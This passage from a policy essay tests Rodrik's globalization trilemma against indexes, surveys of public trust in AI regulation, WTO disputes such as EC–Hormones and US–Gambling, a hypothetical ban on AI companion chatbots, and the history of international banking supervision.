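The indexes themselves probably create some of this trade-off. A dictator without opposition gets a high sovereignty score for holding all the power and a low democracy score for facing no obstacles. When the country holds its first competitive elections, its democracy score rises and its sovereignty score falls, even if its relations with other states have not changed. This explanation fits the timing of the sharpest break in both indexes for developing countries, which came in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and many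 one-party states were giving way to multi-party ones.

The trade-off is harder to test in rich countries because their average democracy score stayed between 0.91 and 0.95 for four decades. Multiplying a score in that range by slightly more than one always gives about 1, so the equation fits even without a trade-off. When Aizenman and Ito included all three scores, democracy got a weight of 1.03 and globalization a weight of almost zero. They then dropped democracy for the rich countries and found weights of 1.04 on globalization and 0.47 on sovereignty, which they call a dilemma. This result cannot show whether integration reduces democracy in rich countries, because almost none of them became less democratic during the period.

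The evidence for the dilemma is also weaker than Aizenman and Ito's high R² (at least 0.93) suggests. R² normally measures how much variation an equation explains, but the left-hand side of this equation is always 1, so there is no variation to explain. An R² of 0.93 here means that the weighted sum typically misses 1 by about a quarter. The positive weights are weak evidence too, because an equation of this form gives positive weights even to unrelated scores.

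A better check is whether the budget stayed fixed. The last column here applies the two weights to the industrialized countries' average scores.

| Period | Globalization | Sovereignty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1981 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 1983–1990 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 1992–1996 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 1999–2006 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| 2009–2016 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.12 |

The sum grew by half. Most of the fall in sovereignty came before 1990, while much of the rise in globalization came later. Aizenman and Ito acknowledge that the sum was below 1 until about 2000 and above it afterwards, and attribute the diverging trends mainly to the formation of the European Union. Rich countries did give up some sovereignty as they integrated, but how much they gave up for a given amount of integration varied greatly.

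They also found that globalization mostly does not go with political trouble, contrary to what Rodrik's account of the golden straitjacket suggests. More globalized developing countries were more stable politically, and more globalized countries, both rich and developing, were less likely to have a financial crisis the following year. Among rich countries, globalization was linked to political stability when the equation also included democracy, but not when it included sovereignty instead. These results do not show that integration makes countries more stable, since stable countries may also find it easier to integrate, but they do make it harder to argue that integration usually ends in a crisis like Argentina's in 2001.

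### Counting treaties as lost sovereignty

Funke and Zhong (2020), in *The political globalisation trilemma revisited*, measured sovereignty by what a country has promised to other countries. A country scores lower the more multilateral treaties it has signed, the more international organizations it belongs to and the more varied its treaty partners are. This is closer to what Rodrik means by sovereignty. But Aizenman and Ito counted much the same information as part of globalization, so signing another treaty makes a country more globalized by their measure and less sovereign by Funke and Zhong's.

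Their other two scores are more conventional. The economic globalization score covers tariffs, trade regulation, trade agreements, and limits on foreign investment and capital flows. The democracy score uses the Varieties of Democracy project's expert ratings of individual liberty and of how far courts and legislatures constrain the government. All three scores run from 1 to 10 and cover 165 countries from 2006 to 2017.

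In 2017, countries with more open economies had less sovereignty, as the trilemma predicts. They were also more democratic, even after Funke and Zhong controlled for sovereignty. This second result goes against the trilemma. If the three goals compete, the country with the more open economy should be less democratic than another with equal sovereignty.

Funke and Zhong also followed countries over time, using what econometricians call an error-correction model. They assume that each country's sovereignty score has a long-run level that depends on its other two scores. When a country opens its economy, the long-run level falls, and its actual score should then drift down to meet it. In simplified form, their preferred estimate is

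long-run sovereignty = country constant − 0.18 × globalization − 0.13 × democracy

yearly change in sovereignty = −0.33 × (last year's score − long-run level) + short-run effects

A country therefore closes about a third of the gap each year. Both long-run effects are negative and statistically significant, which Funke and Zhong take as confirmation of the trilemma.

The effects are small, though. By this estimate, a country that rose nine points on both the globalization and democracy scales, from the bottom to the top, would eventually lose 2.8 of the nine points of sovereignty. This trade-off is much weaker than having to choose two goals out of three. Some of it may come from the scoring, since a new trade treaty can both raise a country's globalization score and lower its sovereignty score.

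The result also depends on the method. Funke and Zhong estimated the equation in three ways, and only one produced significant long-run effects. That method assumes the long-run effects are the same in every country but lets countries adjust at different speeds. They preferred it because a statistical test showed no significant difference between the three, in which case the most precise estimate is the natural choice. With only twelve years of data per country, however, such a test could easily miss a real difference. They had also removed 13 countries as outliers, including Singapore, Hong Kong, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are some of the places where one would most expect to find a golden straitjacket.

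Funke and Zhong explain their disagreement with Aizenman and Ito mainly by the choice of democracy score. Expert ratings pick up gradual declines, like those in Hungary and Poland, that older indexes can miss. Aizenman and Ito similarly note that their own index may be too coarse to capture changes like the one that led the Economist Intelligence Unit to downgrade the United States from a "full" to a "flawed" democracy in 2016. Funke and Zhong published a journal version of their paper in 2024.

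For AI, the larger problem is that both pairs of researchers mostly measured shallow integration, such as low tariffs and few capital controls, rather than the deep integration that the trilemma is about. Aizenman and Ito also left out cross-border information flows because they considered them less relevant to their definition of globalization. If all of a country's hospitals and schools started using a foreign chatbot, its score on either globalization index would barely change.

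### Gaining on all three at once

In *The Rodrik Trilemma and the Dahrendorf Quandary*, Anheier and Filip compared how rich and upper-middle-income countries changed between 1991 and 2014. They tested Rodrik's claim together with an older one by the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who warned in 1995 that countries would stay competitive only by damaging social cohesion or restricting political freedom.

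Of the 34 countries, only five fit either claim. About twice as many had moderate growth in economic globalization, liberal democracy and social cohesion together, and an even larger group globalized without much strain on society. Every country was more globalized in 2014 than in the early 1990s, while democracy stayed fairly stable in most. Anheier concluded in a lecture on these results that economic globalization, social cohesion, democracy and the nation-state can all grow at once, "but not in full."

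That last condition is important because Rodrik claims that a country cannot fully achieve all three goals at once. A country that starts well short of that limit can make progress on all three for years. Anheier and Filip's results are therefore good evidence that the trade-off does not constrain most rich countries most of the time, but weak evidence that there is no limit. Anheier also suggests that the damage may take longer than 25 years to appear, and mentions Poland, Hungary and the United States as possible examples.

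Switzerland challenges the trilemma more directly. Funke and Zhong describe it as a country with a long tradition of direct democracy, almost unrestricted access to the EU's internal market, and a fierce attachment to its sovereignty. If Switzerland had all three in full, it alone would refute a strict claim that they cannot coexist. But market access usually comes with conditions about whose rules apply, and an index of tariffs and treaties does not record who wrote those rules.

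Formal democracy scores change little in rich countries, so it helps to look for signs of strain instead. Anheier and Filip (2021), in *The Dahrendorf Quandary, Crisis Severity, and Country Performance*, did this for 19 European countries and the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. Their measure of strain on democracy combines low turnout, votes for anti-system parties, and the share of people dissatisfied with how democracy works. They scored the severity of each country's crisis separately, giving most weight to years in which the economy shrank. The tensions Dahrendorf described were stronger where the crisis was worse, but they found no clear link to nationalist policies or votes for authoritarian parties by 2019. They conclude that much depends on how well governments prepare for and handle the negative effects of globalization.

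The sample leaves out Japan and South Korea, which lacked comparable data on social cohesion, and includes no developing countries. With twenty countries and one crisis, it is also hard to separate the effect of globalization from that of a bad recession, which would make voters unhappy in a closed economy too.

None of this work can show that fully combining the three goals is impossible. If no country has ever done it, the reason may be that no government has seriously tried. The statistics do support a modest trade-off between economic integration and some kinds of sovereignty. They give little reason to think that integration on the scale of the past forty years forces rich countries to give up democracy.

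### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Rodrik's argument assumes that people in different countries want different rules. Their feelings about AI do differ. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent in South Korea.

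Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by phone, in person or, in Australia, online. In March it asked 3,605 Americans the same questions. The table gives the percentage in the median country.

| Regulator | A lot of or some trust | Not too much or no trust | Not sure |
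|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 | 12 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| United States | 37 | 48 | 11 |
| China | 27 | 60 | 13 |

People thus have the least trust in the United States and China, the home states of nearly all the leading AI developers. This is a problem for any arrangement in which host states rely on the home state to supervise its companies. But at least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, and more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

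Trust in national regulators varied even more, from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. Around four in ten Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI, nearly twice as many as trusted their own government. For them, having the EU set the rules might feel like a gain in control. But about seven in ten adults in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU on AI, while Italians were about as skeptical as Greeks. Americans trusted the EU (43 percent) almost as much as their own country (44 percent).

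These answers probably reflect what people think of governments in general more than what they know about AI policy. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, yet 89 percent trusted India to regulate it. In Poland, 61 percent of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17 percent of those with an unfavorable view. In Germany, 43 percent of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU, compared with 78 percent of other Germans. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A change of president could plausibly reverse that gap without any change in AI law.

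Survey results also depend on wording and sampling. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, reports from Stanford HAI's 2026 index that only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that comparison, where the average was 54 percent. That is 13 points lower than Pew's figure for the United States, so neither figure should be taken as exact.

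### National or international rules?

A person can trust both the German government and the EU, so Pew's questions do not show which one people would choose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring this choice with an experiment in December 2025. They recruited 14,239 people through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

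Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether they put government authorities or technology firms in charge, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because the experiment combined these features at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

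Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They preferred international to national rules by only roughly 3 points. If these effects simply add up, the average person would rather have a national rule that protects safety than an international rule that promotes innovation. This suggests many voters would accept rules from either level if they liked what the rules did. Even the less popular options got ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

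The small average combines countries with different preferences. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. International rules are therefore less popular in the two countries whose participation would matter most. This could be because people in host states hope to gain influence over foreign developers, while people in home states have less to gain, but the survey does not show that respondents reasoned this way. The Chinese answers may also be less reliable because they come from an online panel in a country where criticizing government policy can be risky.

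Pew found extremely high trust in the national government in India, yet the Indians in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred international rules. The samples differ, since Pew interviewed people face to face and the experiment used an online panel, which leaves out many poorer Indians. But the two results are compatible, because someone who trusts the Indian government may also want it to negotiate rules with other countries.

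Countries differed less over the aims of regulation. People in all seven preferred safety to innovation, most strongly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, though the result for China was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the premise that countries want different rules, at least when the aims are stated this broadly. Two countries that both choose safety may still disagree about what counts as harm, and the experiment did not cover speech or privacy, where disagreement is probably sharper.

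Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that policy is out of step with public opinion, above all in the United States, where the government has emphasized innovation and a leading role for companies. Lobbying and party politics, perhaps along with the fear of falling behind China, are more likely explanations for this than a golden straitjacket. Global markets constrain the United States less than almost any other country, because so many of the developers and so much of the computing power are already there.

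Neither Pew nor Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between the trilemma's goals. The nearest question, put to respondents before the experiment, was how far they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed more strongly also showed a stronger preference for international AI rules. But the question was about global problems in general, and the trade-off was between sovereignty and cooperation, not sovereignty and market access. Nobody had to say whether they would wait a year for a new model, or pay more for it, so that their own parliament could set the rules. Researchers could test this by adding a launch delay or a higher price to the features in a similar experiment.

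## Case histories from trade

Trade disputes are better evidence than tariff and treaty indexes of what happens when a trade agreement conflicts with a law that voters like. The indexes contain little information about such conflicts, whereas in a dispute the complaining government has to name the foreign law it objects to, and arbitrators sometimes estimate the annual damage in money.

### From tariffs to domestic law

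The GATT dealt mainly with tariffs and quotas, left out services, farming and textiles, and placed few demands on developing countries. Governments could also renegotiate its terms. Rodrik recounts in *Globalization's Wrong Turn* (2019) that when garment imports surged in the early 1970s, rich and developing countries negotiated a special regime that let the rich ones bring back quotas. Exports still rose from less than 5 percent of world output in 1945 to 16 percent in 1981. Rodrik credits the loose rules, though recovery from the war and cheaper shipping must have helped too.

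The GATT already limited domestic law in one respect by requiring each country to treat imported goods no worse than its own. A law that banned a product, whether imported or domestic, would normally pass that test. A government that lost a case could also block the ruling.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, made rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. New agreements also set tests that domestic rules must pass even when they treat foreigners and locals alike, which is a form of deep integration.

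The SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, lets each country decide how much risk to accept, but the country's rules must rest on a scientific risk assessment. If an international standard exists, a country must use it or justify a stricter rule. It may not restrict trade more than its chosen level of safety requires, or keep imports out by being much stricter about one risk than about a similar one. Where the science is incomplete, a government may act provisionally while it looks for more evidence.

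The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers most other rules for goods, from labels to electrical safety. It does not require a risk assessment. Its main test is whether a rule restricts trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or preventing deception, given the risks of not achieving that aim. Governments also have to base their rules on international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

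### EC–Hormones: a popular ban on beef

In the 1980s the European Communities, now the EU, banned growth hormones in cattle and closed their market to meat from treated animals. The ban applied to European farmers as well as foreign ones. It hit American exporters hard because about two-thirds of American cattle receive hormones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017).

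European consumers had reasons to distrust hormone-treated beef. In the 1970s French veal producers illegally used a synthetic hormone, and people linked it to hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. Mad cow disease, which has nothing to do with hormones, later made shoppers even more wary. But the EU also had expensive beef surpluses, and many of its cattle producers feared cheap American meat. The ban therefore served both consumers and a protected industry, and it is hard to tell how much each helped keep it in place.

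The United States first responded without a ruling, charging 100 percent tariffs on about $93 million of European goods a year from 1989 to 1996. It then took the case to the new WTO, where a panel ruled in August 1997 that the ban broke the SPS Agreement because it departed from international standards, lacked a risk assessment, and treated similar risks differently without good reason.

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, took a narrower view in early 1998. It held that a country does not have to conform to international standards and may aim for a higher level of protection. But the EU still lost because it had no adequate risk assessment. An arbitrator gave it until May 13, 1999, to comply. The EU commissioned 17 studies, missed the deadline and kept the ban.

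The United States then asked for permission to retaliate against $202 million of European exports a year. WTO arbitrators allowed $116.8 million, and the European Commission's *WT/DS48* reports that Canada was allowed another C$11.3 million. In July 1999 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese, Dijon mustard, truffles and dozens of other foods. It spared British products because Britain supported lifting the ban.

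In 2003 the EU revised the law to ban one hormone, estradiol-17β, permanently as a carcinogen and the other five provisionally, under the SPS Agreement's provision for cases where the science is incomplete. The EU argued that it now complied and that the tariffs should end. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2007 that nobody knew whether hormone residues in meat added to the risk of cancer. In 2008 a panel found the EU's evidence insufficient, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding and let both the ban and the tariffs stand. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers saw this as a precedent for giving governments more latitude when the evidence does not permit an objective assessment of the risk.

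The two sides settled in 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, starting at 20,000 tonnes a year and later rising to 45,000, and the United States agreed to phase out its tariffs. WTO rules required the EU to offer the quota to other countries, and American producers complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina had filled it. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The European Parliament approved this by 457 votes to 140. The ban remained in force, but European farmers faced more competition from beef that complied with it.

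### US–Gambling: a ban on an online service

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which dates from 1995, each country lists the kinds of services it opens to foreign suppliers and keeps much more freedom to regulate the rest. The American list, which negotiators drew up in 1994 before online casinos existed, included recreational services other than sporting.

By 2001, Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 70,000 people, had 93 licensed gambling organizations employing 1,900 people. The United States had meanwhile begun to prosecute Americans who ran offshore betting sites. One of them, the former stock trader Jay Cohen, received a 21-month prison sentence (Wohl 2009, *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*). A Texas lawyer who heard about the case concluded that the prosecutions violated GATS, and Antigua's prime minister hired him to bring a complaint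 in 2003.

The United States replied that it had never meant to open its gambling market. The panel had "some sympathy" with this but ruled that a commitment depends on the wording of the treaty, not on what one party intended. The Appellate Body agreed in 2005 and treated a complete ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero, which is forbidden in a sector that a country has opened.

GATS has an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. Countries with large Muslim populations use the same kind of exception to restrict trade in alcohol. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary for these purposes. But the exception also rules out arbitrary discrimination between countries, and the United States failed this condition because a 1978 law, which Congress had extended to the internet in 2000, let American companies take remote bets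 on horse races. The United States could have kept the rest of its ban by either banning these bets too or letting foreign companies take them.

The United States did neither. After losing again in 2007, it withdrew the commitment, the first time a WTO member had done so in response to a ruling. GATS permits this if the country compensates the members it affects. Seven members claimed compensation. The United States settled with Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan by promising to keep open its markets for warehousing, technical testing, research services and some postal services.

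Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, nearly three times its GDP. The United States put the damage at $500,000. The arbitrator made two estimates, shown here in millions of dollars a year.

| Step | Using gambling revenue | Using staff numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua's loss of revenue after 2001 | 304 | 196 |
| Adjusted for Antigua's falling share of the regional market | 164 | 128 |
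| Horse racing only (11 percent) | 18 | 14 |
| Adjusted for growth in American betting on horses | 23 | 18 |

The average, rounded up, is $21 million. The third step made the biggest difference. There, the arbitrator assumed that the United States would have complied by opening only horse racing to foreigners. If the arbitrator had assumed that it would open the whole market, the award would have been more than $140 million.

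Antigua then had trouble using even the smaller sum. Nearly half of its imports came from the United States, but these were less than 0.02 percent of American exports, so a tariff would have hurt Antiguans and had little effect on American exporters. The WTO therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by selling unlicensed copies of films and software. Selling $21 million of copies within Antigua would have required the average resident to spend an extra $300 a year on them. Other countries would still have had to block imports of the copies wherever the originals were under copyright. Antigua also risked losing its preferential access to the American market and damaging its reputation with investors. By mid-2009 its government had not introduced the necessary legislation, and the US Trade Representative still lists the dispute, *Measures Affecting the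 Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, as pending.

### Paying to keep a rule

Both governments lost in court and kept their bans. Under these rules, then, a government could in effect keep a democratically chosen ban that conflicted with integration if it accepted a trade penalty. The penalties were also small. The retaliation over beef covered exports worth about 30 cents a year for each EU resident, and Antigua's award came to about 7 cents per American. These figures are for sales, so the loss of income would have been smaller.

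Retaliation over the ban on hormone-treated beef hurt French cheesemakers rather than the people who wanted the ban. Retaliation is meant to give such exporters a reason to lobby against a policy they would otherwise ignore, and it sometimes succeeds. In a dispute over bananas, the WTO gave Ecuador the right to suspend European intellectual property rights worth $202 million a year. European spirits producers immediately pressed the EU to settle, and it did so in 2001, before Ecuador had suspended anything. A small country that wins a case can therefore succeed, although Antigua did not.

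A small country that wanted to keep a banned product out would probably find it harder to pay, because it would depend on large partners, as Hirschman described. Neither dispute tests this directly, because the world's two largest economies at the time were the ones that kept their bans. Antigua was on the other side, trying to make a large country pay. A study by Busch and Reinhardt, cited by Wohl, provides broader evidence on that problem. It found that developing countries won full concessions in 50 percent of their WTO complaints, compared with 74 percent for developed countries.

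Those percentages also suggest that EC–Hormones and US–Gambling are unusual, since governments gave complainants everything they asked for at least half the time. The two disputes became famous partly because the losers held out. Rodrik mentions two cases in which developing countries successfully challenged American rules, on gasoline and shrimp fishing, and the United States changed how it applied both. Governments may also have dropped bills because they expected a complaint, and those bills would not appear in any list of disputes. EC–Hormones and US–Gambling show that a large economy can keep a popular rule after losing, but not how often this happens or how many rules governments never tried to pass.

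Another reason for caution in applying EC–Hormones to the trilemma is that the EU had already moved this decision above the nation-state. Pooling the decision made the ban much easier to defend against American pressure, but it forced Britain to apply a ban that its government wanted to lift.

A government can also resist by moving slowly. The United States won a WTO case in 2006 over Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops. Twenty years later, the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) still reported that a committee vote on two soybeans and one type of maize had ended in "no opinion."

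### Enforcement after 2019

This system needed judges to decide who had broken the rules and arbitrators to limit the punishment. For several years the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, and since December 11, 2019, it has had too few members to hear appeals. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on November 24, 2026, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies and the United States refused for the 102nd time. The American government argues that the judges created obligations members had never accepted, and it has listed 56 examples. Whatever the legal merits of this complaint, the gambling case helps explain it, because the United States lost over a promise it did not know it had made.

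Panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. A repair is not close. *TIMELINE* (Trade β Blog, 2026) describes years of reform talks in which members have failed to narrow their differences, including a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 that produced no meaningful outcome.

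A country that wants to ban a foreign service now has less to fear from a WTO ruling and more to fear from a powerful trading partner, because nobody limits retaliation outside the WTO. WTO arbitrators cut the retaliation the United States requested over beef by 42 percent and the amount Antigua requested over gambling by more than 99 percent. In April 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on nearly all its trading partners without seeking a WTO ruling. By late 2026, after investigations under its own trade law, it was charging additional duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods, with some exemptions. The United States objected when Brazil asked the WTO for a panel in November. Under WTO rules it can delay the panel but cannot block it alone, though it could later appeal an unfavorable ruling to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges.

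Even the EU has been more accommodating than it was over beef. Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the EU was preparing to accept new American tariffs once the existing ones lapsed. The comparison is imperfect, because the recent tariffs affect far more trade than the $116.8 million affected in 1999. The United States has also used trade talks to press for changes in domestic law. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reported that in August it urged the EU to ease rules that hold large companies responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. It has applied similar pressure over technology law.

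About 72 percent of world trade in goods still takes place on the WTO's standard terms, under which a country applies the same tariff to all members, according to Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10 pct lower* (2026). This suggests that most governments still find the rules useful, but it does not show that they could enforce them against the United States.

### Could a country ban an AI service?

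Suppose a country bans AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners) after several teenagers come to harm. All the popular companions run on servers abroad, and one of their home countries complains to the WTO.

The panel would first have to decide whether a companion is a good or a service. A toy with a chatbot inside is a good, so the agreement on technical barriers would apply. An online chatbot looks more like a service. But *The International Trade Regime and the Quest for Free Digital Trade* (Azmeh, Foster and Echavarri, 2020) points out that WTO law does not clearly define either term, and that some governments want software, books and films to count as goods even when people download them. An open-weight model that someone runs at home would be especially hard to classify. The country would not need the kind of risk assessment that the EU lacked in any of these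 cases, because the SPS Agreement covers only food safety and animal and plant health.

If the companion is a service, whether a country can ban it depends on the country's GATS list. A country that never opened the relevant sector could ban companions, provided that it did not single out those from, say, China. Many of the lists were written in the 1990s without chatbots in mind, but the gambling panel focused on the wording. A government that opened data processing or entertainment may therefore have opened its market to companions too. It could argue that an old commitment does not cover a new technology, but WTO members still dispute this.

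They also disagree about whether an online service comes to the customer or the customer in effect travels abroad to use it. Countries have generally placed fewer restrictions on what their citizens buy abroad, so a panel that took the second view would be more likely to find that the ban broke a promise.

The country would then have to rely on an exception, such as those for public morals or human health. A panel would look at how serious the harm is, how much the ban reduces it, and whether a milder measure would work about as well. Good evidence that AI companions harm teenagers would support a ban for minors, but would be weaker support for a ban for adults, especially if reliable age checks were available.

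Equal treatment might be the hardest condition to meet. If the government let a local company keep selling an AI companion, it would repeat the American mistake over horse racing. An exemption for a therapy chatbot run by the national health service would be easier to defend, but only if the chatbot worked differently from AI companions and foreign developers could qualify on the same terms.

The remedy would depend on similar details. Suppose, as an invented example, that without the ban foreign companions would earn $50 million a year in the country, a tenth of it from the kind of product that the government lets local companies sell. An arbitrator who followed the gambling award would count only that tenth and allow $5 million in retaliation, which the country could probably afford. But the home state might skip the WTO and put a 10 percent tariff on $10 billion of the country's exports,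 which would mean up to $1 billion a year in duties. Even if the country then won a WTO case against the tariff, the home state could appeal to the empty appeals court and keep charging it.

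## Case histories from banking regulation

In trade, governments had a treaty and, until 2019, a working appeals court, but bank supervisors have never had either. Since 1974 they have relied on standards that are not legally binding on states. This approach worked fairly well for writing common rules, but much less well when a bank with business in several countries failed.

### Herstatt and the Basel Committee

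On June 26, 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency bets. They waited until the German banking day was over, when it was still morning in New York. Banks that had traded currencies with Herstatt had already paid it marks in Frankfurt but did not receive the dollars it owed them in New York. The regulators had done what German law required, but banks abroad took part of the loss.

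At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. According to Goodhart's history of its early years, the governors worried mostly about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last, and less about which country should supervise what. But one of the committee's first products, the Concordat of 1975, dealt with that question. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the aim was to let no bank escape supervision.

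Under the Concordat, the home state was mainly responsible for supervising the solvency of a bank's foreign branches, because a branch is legally part of the parent bank. The host state was mainly responsible for that of subsidiaries, which are separate companies under local law. Under this division, a bank could operate without any single state supervising the whole group. One such bank, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, had its legal home in Luxembourg, did much of its business from London, and collapsed in 1991 after years of fraud. The committee's 1992 standards allowed a host state to keep out a bank whose home state did not supervise the entire group.

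### The 8 percent standard

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in or left in. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. In the early 1980s Latin American governments struggled to repay their loans, and the committee feared that the big international banks had too little capital to cope. But capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so a country that raised its requirement alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Other countries then had reason to worry about their banks' access to New York and London. Their position was much like that of the home state in the earlier worked example, which adopts a safeguard to keep its foreign markets.

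The committee published the Basel Capital Accord in July 1988, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply. The rule was

capital ≥ 8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

where each A is the amount of one kind of asset and each w is a weight for its risk. The weight was 100 percent for loans to companies, 50 percent for home mortgages and zero for the bonds of rich countries' governments. A bank with $100 million in each needed $8 million of capital for the company loans, $4 million for the mortgages and nothing for the bonds.

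Officials from central banks and supervisory agencies negotiated the accord. It was not a treaty, no parliament ratified it, and it took effect in each state only when that state wrote it into its own law. Even so, the BIS reports that virtually every country with active international banks adopted it.

Even where countries adopted the capital ratio, it could be a poor measure of a bank's safety. Banks needed as much capital for a loan to a risky company as for a loan to a sound one, so they had a reason to prefer the risky company, which paid more interest. From the end of 1997, banks could also use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading. By the height of the 2008 crisis, many people had stopped believing banks' reported ratios.

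### Fortis and Iceland

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, had a balance sheet more than twice the size of Belgium's economy. In 2007 it agreed to pay €24 billion for its part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, just as borrowing became difficult. On September 28, 2008, as depositors withdrew their money, three governments agreed to invest €11.2 billion in Fortis. Belgium would put in €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion, with each government investing in the part of the bank in its own country.

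The plan lasted five days. On October 3 the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion. Belgium spent another €4.7 billion on the rest of Fortis Bank and arranged to sell three-quarters of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Shareholders sued, a Brussels court suspended the sale, and the Belgian prime minister, Yves Leterme, resigned over allegations that his government had tried to influence the judges. The sale went through on revised terms in 2009.

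Schoenmaker's model predicts that governments in this position will each wait for the others to pay. These governments did pay, and depositors lost nothing, but each government ended up paying for the bank's operations within its own borders, and the bank did not survive as a single company. This result is better than the model predicts, but it is also discouraging, because three neighbors that shared a currency and had cooperated for decades could not sustain a joint rescue for a week.

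Iceland's three large banks had assets worth about ten times the country's annual output. One of them, Landsbanki, collected savings online in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. European rules let it do this through branches under its Icelandic license, so Iceland was responsible for supervising the branches and insuring their deposits. The insurance was supposed to cover about €20,000 per saver, but the Icelandic fund held only a tiny fraction of what that would cost.

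All three banks failed in October 2008. Iceland moved domestic deposits into new banks and left foreign deposits in the failed ones. Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under a law best known for its anti-terrorism measures and paid the bank's British savers in full, at a cost of about £4.5 billion. The Netherlands paid Dutch savers up to €100,000 each. The two governments then asked Iceland to repay the portion its deposit insurance should have covered, which was £2.35 billion for Britain and €1.3 billion for the Netherlands, or about €12,000 in total for every Icelander.

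Iceland's parliament approved repayment, but the president refused to sign the bill, which sent it to a referendum. In March 2010, 93 percent of voters rejected the terms, and in April 2011 about 60 percent rejected a milder version. In 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that the law had not obliged Iceland's government to pay when the insurance fund could not. Landsbanki's estate had repaid the deposits by early 2016 because Iceland had moved depositors ahead of other creditors, so much of the final loss fell on the bank's bondholders.

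This is one of the few times voters decided directly what they would pay for financial integration. They refused, and could do so because richer governments had already protected the savers. Kaupthing, another of the three banks, had taken British deposits through a British subsidiary, so British regulators could shut the subsidiary down and move the savings to another bank the same day, without waiting for Iceland.

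### American control and European pooling

The United States chose stronger host-state control. In February 2014 the Federal Reserve required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of American assets outside their branches to put their American subsidiaries under one US holding company, which must meet American rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests. The Federal Reserve had lent heavily to foreign banks during the crisis and no longer wanted to rely on foreign parents to support their American subsidiaries. Barclays and Deutsche Bank had also reorganized to avoid a 2010 law that would have made their existing American holding companies hold more capital.

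The American rules for foreign banks apply the Bretton Woods compromise to banking. Foreign banks can still enter the US market, but on terms that American officials set under an act of Congress. This reduces integration, because capital that a bank must keep in New York is not available to cover a loss in Frankfurt. The European Commission objected and hinted at retaliation, and in 2019 the EU adopted a similar requirement for large foreign banks.

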